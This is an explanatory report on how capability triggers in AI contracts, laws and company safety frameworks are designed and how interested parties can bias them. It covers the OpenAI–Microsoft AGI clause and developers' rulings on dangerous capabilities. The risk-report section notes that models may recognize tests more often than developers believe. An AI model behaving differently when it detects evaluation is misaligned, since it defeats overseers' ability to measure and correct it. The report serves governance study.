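# Designing capability declaration triggers that resist manipulation by interested parties

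## What is a capability declaration trigger, and who has reason to tamper with it?

A capability declaration trigger, or capability trigger, is a rule that attaches a financial or legal consequence to a finding that an artificial intelligence (AI) system has reached a stated capability. Companies write these rules into contracts and their own safety policies, and legislatures write them into statutes. The finding may end a contract, require an investor to pay money, or oblige a developer to hold a model back. Insurance and public health used triggers earlier. *Designing Trigger Mechanisms for Epidemic and Pandemic Financing and Response* (Madhav, Oppenheim and Stefan) describes a trigger as a set of conditions, agreed in advance, that determines whether and when money or help is provided. With AI, the people who measure, report or rule on a capability often stand to gain or lose from the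 finding.

In a hypothetical licence, a developer lets an industrial firm use all its models at a fixed low price until a model "can do the work of a professional engineer". Both sides signed because they thought they knew what that phrase meant. Once the licence ends, the developer may charge the firm and its competitors as much as they will pay.

### The parts of a trigger

The condition is the state of the world that the parties care about, here that a machine can stand in for a salaried engineer. Nobody can measure that directly, so the parties need an indicator, a measurable proxy for the capability, such as a score on the examination that human engineers sit. The threshold is the level at which the trigger operates, say 70 percent. The data source is the person or body that supplies the score. The decider is the person, panel, court or formula whose finding brings about the consequence,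 which here is the end of the licence. The default is what happens if the panel never meets or splits evenly, or if nobody runs the examination. The sentence in the invented licence specifies only the condition and the consequence, and omits the other five parts.

Even the condition is harder to draft than it seems. Insurers call this part the event definition, and Madhav and colleagues recall the litigation over whether the two planes that struck the World Trade Center in 2001 made one insured event or two. Large sums depended on the answer. The licence has similar gaps. If one model drafts the plans and another checks them, it is unclear whether "a model" has done the work. It is also unclear whether an engineer's model counts if it needs a human to catch one error a week.

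The European Union's AI Act specifies every part of such a trigger. Under *Article 51*, the condition is that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", which put it in the class of models with systemic risk. The indicator is the amount of computation used in training, and the threshold is 10^25 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic. The data source is the developer, which has two weeks under *Article 52* to report that its model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. In the same notice, the developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission, the EU's executive, decides whether to accept the argument. The consequence is the classification and the duties that come with it. By default, the law presumes that a model above the threshold has the capabilities, so the developer must show that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission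 may also designate a model that nobody reported. If it designates a model on its own initiative, the developer must wait six months before asking it to reconsider, and must then give new reasons.

### Numbers, judgement and mixtures

A parametric trigger operates when a measured quantity crosses a preset value, without proof of actual loss. The term comes from insurance, where a parametric policy pays when an event of an agreed severity occurs, according to the Financial Protection Forum's *Disaster Risk Finance Instruments*. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is an example from AI that anyone can apply with two figures, a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. The law covers any foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations and keeps its strictest rules for developers with at least $500 million in revenue, according to the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier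 Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026).

A discretionary trigger takes effect when a named decider judges that a described condition is met. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, adopted one in November 2026. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the pledge that for 14 days after training "each model that advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The pledge sets no numerical threshold for the frontier and names no outside judge.

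The EU rule uses both a number and judgement. Meeting the number creates a presumption, and the Commission can reach the same result by judgement when the number isn't met. The parties to the engineering licence could end it at a score of 70 percent on the examination, end it when three senior engineers agree that the phrase fits, or convene the three engineers once the score reaches 70 percent.

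Each form has a known weakness. A preset number allows a fast decision, and Madhav and colleagues add that it shields the decision from political pressure because the hard choice is made before the crisis. But it can only register what its designers thought to measure. Judgement can account for the unexpected, but it can also be swayed by fear of losing votes or damaging the economy. Banking offers some evidence of how outsiders see the difference. Regulators or a formula can force certain bonds, known as CoCos, to absorb a failing bank's losses. VoxEU's *The real consequences of CoCo issuance* reports that these bonds significantly lowered the market price of insurance against the bank's default only when they had a mechanical trigger as well as a discretionary one. It gives uncertainty about what the regulator would decide as the most likely reason. The finding is evidence about investors'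 confidence, not about whether the mechanical triggers worked.

### False triggers and missed triggers

A trigger can operate when it should not, or fail to operate when it should. The possibilities for the licence are as follows.

| | A model can do an engineer's work | No model can do an engineer's work |
|---|---|---|
| **The trigger operates** | Correct: the licence ends as both sides intended | False trigger: the firm loses its cheap access while it still needs all its engineers |
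| **The trigger does not operate** | Missed trigger: the developer goes on supplying an engineer's labour at the old price | Correct: the licence runs on |

Either error can occur without anyone tampering with the trigger. According to NAIC, the association of American insurance regulators, Malawi bought parametric drought cover before the 2015–2016 growing season, but many of its farmers had switched to a crop with a shorter growing cycle that was more exposed to the drought than the insurer's model assumed. The model underestimated the losses, and the policy paid out only after an investigation and a recalibration. Insurers call this kind of mismatch basis risk.

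A training-compute threshold produces both false triggers and missed ones. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, finds no strong technical basis for the 10^26 line. No model on the market had crossed it when the Biden administration first used it in 2023, and Grok 3 was the first to do so, in February 2025. The research group Epoch AI projects roughly 30 notable models above the line by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of them will presumably be far behind the frontier by then, so they would be false triggers. The threshold can also miss capable models that fall below it. A developer can distil a large model into a small one that inherits much of its behaviour for a fraction of the computation, and newer reasoning models do much of their computing after training, when they answer a query. Moving the line up or down would reduce one error only by increasing the other, because the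 fault lies in using training compute as the indicator.

The two errors also hurt different people. With a disaster policy, a false trigger costs the investors who put up the capital, and a missed one costs the country that expected help. So besides disagreeing about where the line should go, each party prefers the error that hurts the other.

### Incentives in both directions

A developer gains from a finding that frees it from an obligation or brings in money. Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Fortune (2025) reported, and Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology would end when it did. OpenAI had publicly defined AGI as a system that performs most economically valuable cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. The two companies later agreed that an expert panel would verify any declaration, and under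 subsequent terms OpenAI's revenue share payments to Microsoft continue ["independent of OpenAI's technology progress"]. A developer can also receive money for reaching a milestone. In the filings on Amazon's investment in OpenAI, GeekWire found a "Mandatory Funding Event" that obliges Amazon to buy all its remaining shares within five business days. The public version of the filing omits the definition, so outsiders cannot tell whether the milestone concerns capability.

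The same developer loses when a finding leads to safeguards, a review or a delay. Anthropic's 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, recommends for the industry, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the gap as a sign of investor pressure. Anthropic had gone public earlier that month, and its shares had since dipped below the offer price. Under the pledge's wording, a finding that a new model merely matches the frontier would exempt the company from the wait. None of this shows that Anthropic will bias the finding. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the incentive still exists, and a trigger also has to resist tampering under less scrupulous management.

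Other parties also have stakes. The developer's investors usually want what it wants but are less patient. Rivals care about their relative position. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei first called for a slowdown, in September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public; a rule that slows every laboratory equally also tends to preserve their order. Madhav and colleagues observe that insurers and other providers of capital may demand indisputable confirmation before they pay, while beneficiaries want the money early and with few criteria. Officials may be biased for or against making a declaration when a payout depends on it, especially if their own agency receives some of the money.

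A government can be both a customer and a regulator of an AI company. The Council on Foreign Relations describes a month in which Anthropic engineers were reportedly helping the US National Security Agency with offensive cyber operations. In the same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models on undefined national security grounds. A government in that position may want a low threshold for restricting everyone else's access and a high one for restricting its own.

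Suppose a safety law borrows the licence's phrase and requires an outside review before the release of any model that "can do the work of a professional engineer". The table shows how each party's interests would affect the wording it asks for. Elicitation here means the effort and technique used to bring out a model's best performance on a test.

| Part | Developer under the licence | Industrial firm under the licence | Developer under the safety law |
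|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | One complete project of professional quality | The whole job, unsupervised, for a year | The whole job in every branch of engineering |
| Indicator | Examination score | Finished projects that clients accepted | Finished projects, including site work |
| Threshold | The human pass mark | Better than most practising engineers | Better than the best engineers |
| Data source | Its own tests, with heavy elicitation | The firm's records of daily use | Its own tests, with light elicitation |
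| Decider | Its own board | A court, after full evidence | Its own chief executive |
| Consequence | Licence ends that day | Two years' notice and a refund | A notice to the regulator, with no delay |
| Default | Silence for 30 days ends the licence | Licence continues | Release goes ahead |

The developer's two columns differ in almost every row, although the phrase, the model and the company are the same. In both, the developer keeps the tests and the decision in-house. An insurer that had covered the firm against losing its licence would agree with the firm on every row before the consequence, where it would want to pay only for losses the firm could prove. A rival developer might prefer the firm's column for the licence, to keep its competitor tied to an old price, and terms much stricter than those in the last column for the safety law. The regulator's wishes are harder to predict, because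 an official who expects blame for a disaster wants a low threshold and wide discretion, while one who expects blame for holding up a useful product wants a number to cite.

An actual company policy and a draft bill give the table some support. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes an earlier Anthropic safety policy that left the "ultimate determination" about a capability threshold to the chief executive and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer. A draft bill by Anthropic that came to light in October 2026 would let the government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill* reports that the draft would in effect make the Commerce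 Department the only agency with that power. Anthropic thus proposed both a threshold that would apply to its own models and the agency that would decide whether a model met it. It has also proposed a safeguard against the industry's own interest, which The Decoder describes as a system that rates and assigns outside evaluators so that developers cannot shop for the most lenient one.

### Honest disagreement and manipulation

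Many disputes over a trigger involve no tampering. A civil engineer who reads the licence will take an engineer's work to mean visiting sites and signing drawings, with personal liability if the bridge fails, while a software engineer will think of code. Scientific American reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude writes over 80 percent of the code that goes into the company's systems, and the quarterly output of its engineers has grown roughly eightfold within a few years. One honest reader will conclude that a model already does an engineer's work, while another will reply that the engineers are still there and are busier than before.

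Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, finds the same problem in proposals to pause recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI systems improve the methods that produce their successors. Does it count if a coding agent tidies up a training pipeline, or if it runs the experiments and picks the best results? Lorica admits to being wary of new regulation, but a supporter of the pause would face the same difficulty.

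Such disputes can arise even when the trigger is a precise number. Madhav and colleagues imagine a policy that pays once 20 people have died of Nipah virus. An outbreak infects 40 people; 20 recover, 19 die within three weeks, and the last patient dies a week later. That death triggers the payout just as the outbreak ends. Investors may call this a false trigger, while the country can say that the money covers a response it has already mounted. Both sides accept the death count but disagree in good faith about what the policy was for.

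Manipulation begins when someone with a stake alters the facts, the measurement or the finding to change the outcome. A rough test is whether a party's position changes when its stakes do. If a developer claims that its model is an engineer under the licence but denies it under the safety law, vague wording is no longer enough to explain its position. It is harder to judge a party that only changes how hard it looks. Madhav and colleagues note that the prospect of a payout may lead a country to look harder for cases of disease, which raises the count without falsifying anything and does some good. Likewise, a developer that hopes to escape its licence will test its model thoroughly, and one that fears a review may test lightly, yet every score either of them reports could be true.

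The remedies differ accordingly. For a vague term, the parties need to agree on examples that would and would not count, then test the draft against them before signing. Madhav and colleagues recommend this kind of testing, using past and hypothetical events. It does not stop a developer from choosing which test runs to report. To counter that, the parties have to give control of the data and the decision to someone without a stake in the outcome, specify how much elicitation the tests must use, and penalize false reports. But an independent decider cannot make up for the parties' failure to agree on what the term means. When OpenAI and Microsoft announced their expert panel, The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* found no clear definition of AGI and no information on the panel's criteria or members, so even a scrupulous panel would have had to invent the threshold before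 applying it.

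## What became of the OpenAI contracts that turned on reaching AGI?

For nearly seven years, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. The companies rewrote the test, then changed who would decide whether it had been met, and in April 2026 replaced it with calendar dates. OpenAI never declared AGI during that time. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording through OpenAI's public statements.

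### A licence for "pre-AGI" technology

In July 2019 OpenAI needed capital for computing power. It planned to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. It chose this over building a product because that would change its focus. Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would lapse once OpenAI reached AGI. The public definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles from April 2018: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

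OpenAI's definition of AGI works well enough as a statement of purpose, but a contract needs a more precise one. One reader could measure "most" work by the number of jobs and another by the wages paid. "Humans" could mean average workers or the best ones. The definition also leaves unclear whether nursing and bricklaying count, and how much supervision a system can need and still be "highly autonomous".

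Only OpenAI could settle these questions, and it stood to gain from the answer. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would point to one high-performing model and declare AGI prematurely (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). Observers also saw the power to declare AGI as leverage for changing Microsoft's rights. Such a trigger can therefore be worth money to the party that decides it, even if it is never invoked, because the other side will pay to remove the threat.

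In 2023 the columnist Matt Levine joked, in a passage that Willison quotes, that OpenAI would build a benign superintelligence, hand its investors a cheque for their capped return and say "bye". The investors would protest but have no legal recourse, because they had signed those terms. The cap was real, and it soon appeared in the definition of AGI.

### The $100 billion test

In December 2024, The Information reported on an undisclosed agreement that OpenAI and Microsoft had made in 2023. Willison recounts that, under the agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate the maximum total profits to which its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled. That sum was about $100 billion, according to documents OpenAI gave to investors.

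A profit figure is easier to audit than the Charter's wording, and in that respect this looks like a parametric trigger. But the reported test was the *ability* to generate profits. A system might have that ability years before it earned the money, so somebody would have to accept a projection of prices, costs and competition. If OpenAI remained the sole decider, as Nolan reports it did until October 2025, it would presumably have relied on its own projection.

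Profit is also a poor indicator of capability. Microsoft reported net income of roughly $100 billion for its 2025 financial year without having built AGI. OpenAI's $100 billion threshold was cumulative, so a popular product with good margins could eventually reach it. Conversely, a very capable system might earn little profit, because competition could push its price close to its cost or the developer could spend everything it earned on the next model. In April 2026 The Next Web, relaying The Wall Street Journal, put OpenAI's expected cash burn at $25 billion against revenue of $30 billion. A company with accounts like those could have a machine that met the Charter's definition and still struggle to show $100 billion in profit. Its managers could also legitimately raise or lower the profit figure by choosing when to hire or build.

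The profit threshold is more defensible than its critics usually allow, because it matched the amount the early investors had been promised. In effect, Microsoft would keep its access until OpenAI could pay what it owed. This protected Microsoft against a premature declaration far better than an argument about the meaning of "most" in OpenAI's definition of AGI. But some people took the word "AGI" at face value and expected the clause to keep the most powerful systems out of a commercial licence. For them, the problem was that a system could likely reach AGI without meeting the profit test.

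### The expert panel

OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, after which Microsoft held a stake of about 27 percent, worth some $135 billion. The terms that OpenAI (2025) published kept the AGI clause but moved the final decision on whether AGI had been reached from OpenAI to an independent expert panel.

If the panel had confirmed that OpenAI had reached AGI, Microsoft would have lost less than under the earlier terms. It would have kept its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI, so the panel's decision could no longer take away the technology Microsoft was selling. Microsoft would still have lost its exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue, and its rights to research, meaning the confidential methods OpenAI uses to develop its models. The research rights would have expired in 2030 in any case.

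That date is useful because it supplies a default, which the earlier versions seem to have lacked, and because it shrinks the reward for tampering as time passes. A false declaration in October 2030 would have ended the research rights less than three months early. The published terms set no such date for the revenue share, so OpenAI would have gone on paying until a panel agreed that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI softened the conflict a little. For every dollar of revenue share that a verdict ended, Microsoft would have got back perhaps 27 cents through the value of its shares, so it would still have had a financial reason to oppose that verdict.

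The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a false declaration but could do nothing if OpenAI failed to declare AGI when it should have. That was reasonable between these two companies, because OpenAI gained from a declaration and could be relied on to make one. Under a safety rule, the developer loses by the finding, so it might never make the declaration that the panel needs before it can act.

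Microsoft also had mixed interests in a declaration of AGI. The agreement let it pursue AGI independently, but if it used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before a declaration, the agreement limited the computing power for its models. OpenAI described the limits as well above what the leading systems of the day had needed. As training runs grew, Microsoft might have come to want the declaration it had once feared. The same agreement contained another capability trigger, which attracted little notice. It allowed OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met "requisite capability criteria". OpenAI did not publish the criteria or say who would apply them.

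Nolan calls the panel a win for Microsoft, and it was, since there had been no outside check before. It is hard to judge how much of an improvement it was, because the companies did not announce who would appoint the members, what evidence they would see, how long they would have or whether the loser could appeal. Those details determine how independent a panel is in practice, as other industries have found with committees that include interested members.

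### How much the wording would decide

Even an impartial panel with full access would have needed a definition of AGI, and small changes in wording can lead to different verdicts. Nolan's paraphrase of OpenAI's public definition covers only *cognitive* tasks and lets a system qualify by matching a human, whereas the Charter refers to all work, including physical work such as plumbing, and requires the system to outperform people.

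Two definitions from Google DeepMind, one of OpenAI's main rivals, differ even more. Shane Legg, a co-founder, uses "Minimal AGI" for an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026) describes a test Hassabis has proposed, which is to train a system only on what was known in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity Einstein completed in 1915. The table applies four tests to three invented systems.

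| Invented system | OpenAI's Charter | Reported profit test | Legg's Minimal AGI | Hassabis's relativity test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equals an ordinary office worker at every desk task, discovers nothing, sells well | No, because it only draws level | Yes, if the sales projections hold | Yes | No |
| Derives general relativity from the physics of 1911 but cannot draw up a café's weekly rota | No | Probably not | No | Yes |
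| Outperforms people at most paid work, manual work included, and its developer gives it away | Yes | Arguable, since it could earn the money but doesn't | Probably | Unknown until somebody runs the test |

The office system is the most likely to come before a real panel. The panel's verdict would depend on whether "outperform" covers a machine that does the same work no better but faster and at a tenth of the cost, which lawyers for either company could argue at length.

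The second system passes Hassabis's test but fails his definition, because drawing up a rota is well within human abilities. Like any indicator, the test can give a result that doesn't match the condition it represents. It would also be awkward to use in a contract. A commercial model's training data already includes textbooks on relativity, so the developer would have to train a separate model on old material, and the panel would have to infer from that model what the commercial one can do. One modern preface left in a scanned book could spoil the result. A failure might mean only that too few texts from before 1911 survive to train a good model.

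Legg's version is easier to test with ordinary tasks, but the word "typically" leaves room for dispute. A panel would have to choose the people, the tasks and the number of failures to allow. If it allowed none, a system that handled thousands of tasks but was fooled by one simple trick would not qualify. If it allowed a few percent, the same system might have qualified a year earlier, and in a contract like Microsoft's that year could be worth billions of dollars.

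### Dates in place of a trigger

On February 27, 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft said in a joint statement that the contractual definition of AGI, and the process for determining whether OpenAI had achieved it, remained the same. The companies still did not publish the definition, so outsiders could not tell whether the $100 billion figure still applied.

That morning OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave an interview to CNBC (2026). He declined to give a timeline for AGI and remarked that people define the term in different ways. When asked whether OpenAI's new deals had limits tied to AGI, he said that the Microsoft agreement had one, but that OpenAI now thought of AGI as "a near term thing" and was not making new deals that stop when it arrives. A vague term is easy to agree to while the event seems remote. As the event gets closer, each side has to weigh the chance that the other's reading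 will win.

Two months later the companies revised the agreement again. Under the April 27 terms, Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but no longer exclusively. Microsoft stops paying OpenAI a share of its revenue. OpenAI keeps paying Microsoft the same percentage through 2030, up to a total cap, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. Willison takes that last condition to mean the AGI clause no longer applies, and reports that The Verge reached the same conclusion. The inference is sound for the revenue share, where the wording is explicit, and for exclusivity, which has already ended. But the terms Willison quotes do not mention the separate rights to research methods, which the 2025 agreement had tied to the panel's verdict or 2030.

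OpenAI lost the chance to end its payments early by reaching AGI, but those payments now have a cap and a final date. Microsoft gave up payments that might have continued well past 2030, but no panel can now end the remaining payments early. OpenAI also gained the freedom to sell elsewhere, and Amazon Web Services announced the next day that it would offer OpenAI's models, according to The Next Web.

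A fixed date is almost impossible to manipulate because it needs no indicator, data source or panel. But it applies whether or not AGI has been reached, which was the condition in the original clause. Even if everyone agrees that OpenAI has built AGI in 2027, Microsoft can go on selling it for another five years. Two companies dividing up revenue can accept this because they can adjust the price to suit the dates. Fixed dates don't work for rules that require developers to add safeguards at dangerous levels of capability, because a safeguard due in 2030 comes too late for a model that becomes dangerous in 2027.

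### Amazon's $35 billion

While the Microsoft clause was being phased out, OpenAI signed another contract with an undisclosed milestone. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a notice to American securities regulators, describes a $50 billion investment in two parts. Amazon owed $15 billion on March 31, subject to closing conditions. It had to invest another $35 billion when OpenAI met "specified milestones" or listed its shares in the United States, whichever came first. The obligation would end if Amazon had not invested the money by December 31, 2028.

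Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), the letter attached to the notice, requires OpenAI to tell Amazon in writing within two business days that a "Mandatory Funding Event" has occurred. Amazon then has five business days from receiving that message to pay. If OpenAI is late, the only consequence is a later payment. A note at the top of the letter describes the redacted passages, which include the definition of the event, as private and "not material". This is surprising, because an event that meets the definition could require Amazon to pay $35 billion.

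The company that receives the money also reports that the payment is due. The hidden definition may name an independent judge, but the visible text does not. The letter does include ordinary commercial protections. OpenAI's chief executive or chief financial officer has to certify that the company's representations are true and that it has kept its side of the agreement. Either party can ask a Delaware court to enforce the deal, without a jury. Damages cannot exceed the unpaid part of the commitment, except in cases of intentional fraud or wilful misconduct. The parties also excluded the rule under which courts sometimes interpret an ambiguous term against whoever drafted it, so neither would gain an advantage in court from a vague milestone the other had written.

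The stock-market listing is a much clearer trigger. Amazon would have to pay four weeks after OpenAI gave notice of a listing or five business days after it publicly filed its registration statement, whichever was later. OpenAI would still choose whether and when to list, but it could hardly fake a public filing.

No one has confirmed whether the hidden milestone was AGI. While the terms were still being negotiated, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on AGI or a listing, citing three people who had communicated with OpenAI executives. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) describes the alternative to a listing as a technological milestone. The companies were vaguer. OpenAI (2026) expected the money "in the coming months when certain conditions are met", and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told CNBC only that it would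 follow "certain milestones".

GeekWire read Altman's remark about new deals as a sign that the milestone was something other than AGI. The remark is some evidence for that but not proof, because Altman was talking about deals that *stop* at AGI, as Microsoft's rights would have done. His answer is also consistent with a payment that *starts* at AGI, which would have given OpenAI even more reason to want the declaration.

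Amazon has since paid in full. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*, a filing of July 31, 2026 shows that Amazon invested $13.7 billion of the second part between April and June and the remaining $21.3 billion after June 30. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon gave no reason for paying. In *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, an article on a Chinese financial news site, 张 relays the Financial Times's account that neither trigger had been met. By that account, Amazon agreed to invest the full sum after OpenAI and Microsoft renegotiated their cloud contract in April, which removed an obstacle to OpenAI's work with Amazon. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership.

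The letter makes this account plausible. It gave Amazon the right to buy any or all of the shares at any time before a Mandatory Funding Event, which would have obliged it to buy all that remained. The first instalment of $13.7 billion therefore appears to have been voluntary, unless a legal restriction had forced Amazon to split the purchase. The price was also fixed, at about $688 a share. Under these terms, the milestone mattered only if Amazon did not want to buy, for instance because OpenAI's value had fallen. The two companies would then have had reason to dispute the definition, but it was not tested because Amazon wanted the shares.

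### The promise to help a rival

The Charter also contains a capability trigger, one that would put OpenAI at a serious disadvantage. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with it and start assisting it. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggests that a typical condition would be a better-than-even chance that the project will succeed within two years.

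That threshold is unusually precise for a statement of principles, but the Charter does not name anyone to estimate the odds. Suppose a rival's researchers put its chances at 60 percent, outside forecasters put them at 45 and OpenAI puts them at 30. Only the rival's estimate would trigger the promise, and the rival would receive the help. OpenAI would be estimating the progress of a competitor whose best models it cannot inspect. The competitor might exaggerate its progress to get the help, or hide it to protect a lead. The odds would also depend on the definition of AGI, since a project could be very likely to reach Legg's Minimal AGI within two years but much less likely to pass the relativity test.

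OpenAI could accept the 60 percent and still decline by judging that the rival was not safety-conscious enough. The Charter sets no test for that either and gives the rival no obvious way to appeal.

The old Microsoft clause gave OpenAI a financial reason to find that AGI had arrived, while the Charter gives it a reason to find that nobody else is close. In February, Altman explained OpenAI's new contracts by saying that AGI was now a near-term prospect. A rival with models of similar strength could cite that comment to ask OpenAI for the assistance promised in the Charter.

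## Who decides today that an AI model has reached a dangerous capability?

The developer decides in nearly every case. It follows a frontier safety framework, a policy it wrote that links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. It runs most of the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. Unlike the AGI declaration in OpenAI's old contract, a finding under a framework requires the developer to spend money and time. Developers have still made several such findings about their own models since 2025.

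### From threshold to safeguards

A framework starts with a threshold written in words. One threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers AI systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

Nobody can observe that condition safely, so developers run warning tests. They may give the model exam questions on laboratory work, have specialists try to get a complete weapon design out of it, or compare how well novices plan a harmless but similar task with and without its help. The warning level, which Google DeepMind calls an "alert threshold", is set below the threshold itself to leave time to prepare. A score above the warning level doesn't establish that the model has reached the threshold, but staff must then investigate further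 and write up the evidence for whoever makes the ruling.

A finding that the model has the capability triggers safeguards. Anthropic's safeguards against weapons misuse include classifiers, programs that screen questions and answers and block the dangerous ones, and tighter security against theft of the model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels: a "High" capability requires safeguards before release, and a "Critical" one requires them during development as well. Most findings therefore attach conditions to a product without stopping it, which helps explain why companies are willing to make them.

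### Who makes the ruling

Under Anthropic's current policy, which took effect in July 2026, staff experts draft a Risk Report every three to six months, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, then judge the risk and decide whether to go ahead. The board learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that Anthropic set up to protect its public mission. Both have to approve the report only when Anthropic's case rests largely on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger that rivals' models already pose.

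At least 200 employees see the whole report, while the public gets a redacted one. An outside reviewer can read almost everything and publish criticism. But the policy requires such a review only when the redactions are significant and the report covers a model that Anthropic has found to be past its threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic wrongly places a model below that threshold, it has no duty to let an outsider check. The Trust can close this gap by requesting a review, a power it gained in April 2026. It must also approve the reviewer. The reviewer still receives the report after the executives have decided and cannot reverse their decision.

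Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of what the public can see. It covers Mythos 5 and a system identified only as "Model 2". Its listed limitations include the possibility that models recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes. One section is Claude's review of the risk assessment.

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership accepts or rejects. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse decisions. OpenAI publishes test results with its major releases but chooses when to involve outside testers. Outsiders have had trouble finding out even who assesses the models. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

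Under the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, internal councils review the company's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. The company aims to inform governments if a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety, but it also decides whether a model poses such a risk.

Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, people from outside the company who have access similar to an employee's. They may well notice a doubtful finding sooner than a reader of the redacted report would, but the July policy gives no outsider a vote on the finding.

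### When a developer cannot rule it out

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards (ASL-3). The company had not established that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out, as it had for every earlier model. In July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks, as High in biology and chemistry, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In August Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an alert threshold for weapons of this kind. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) confirms that multiple companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices develop such weapons.

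Anthropic had adopted the underlying rule in October 2024, when it replaced its list of prespecified tests with a requirement for an "affirmative case" that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This shifts the burden of proof to the developer. The shift matters most when test results are ambiguous. If models scoring below 40 points on a set of tests were plainly harmless and those above 70 plainly dangerous, specialists might still disagree about the scores in between. A model that scored 55 would then be released without safeguards if someone had to prove it dangerous, but with them if the developer had to prove it safe.

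The rule also weakens a developer's reason to test lightly. When doubt triggers safeguards, the developer has a reason to pay for a test that could resolve it. This is a considerable advantage because developers do most of the testing. But it is limited because the developer also decides what counts as ruling out a danger, and an executive in a hurry can decide too early that the evidence is sufficient.

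Precautionary findings produce more false triggers. Classifiers that block weapons research will sometimes block a vaccine researcher, and screening uses computing power. The monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August 2026 adds about 20 percent to its computing needs, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). A precautionary finding also leaves open whether the model has the dangerous capability. Nobody can later count Claude Opus 4 as a correct trigger or a false one, so the 2025 cases provide little evidence about how accurate the warning tests were.

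In August, OpenAI thought its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. On September 1, after further tests, the company declared in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached it. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. It was the first model OpenAI placed at this level, and the company prepared stronger safeguards for its release.

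Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed moving the burden of proof to an earlier stage. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for good results. Ideally, the documents would be safety cases, the evidence-based arguments that nuclear and aviation companies prepare, though OpenAI concedes that it cannot yet make them as rigorous as those industries do. The proposal would burden developers far more than the 2025 practice if they took it seriously, because a company that cannot rule out danger during training may have to stop, whereas at release it can add a classifier and sell the product.

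### What the frameworks commit companies to

In December 2025, a team from SaferAI completed *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compared the published policies of 12 companies with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The team scored each policy on 65 weighted criteria in four areas: how the company identifies risks, analyses them, treats them and governs the process. It gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each score.

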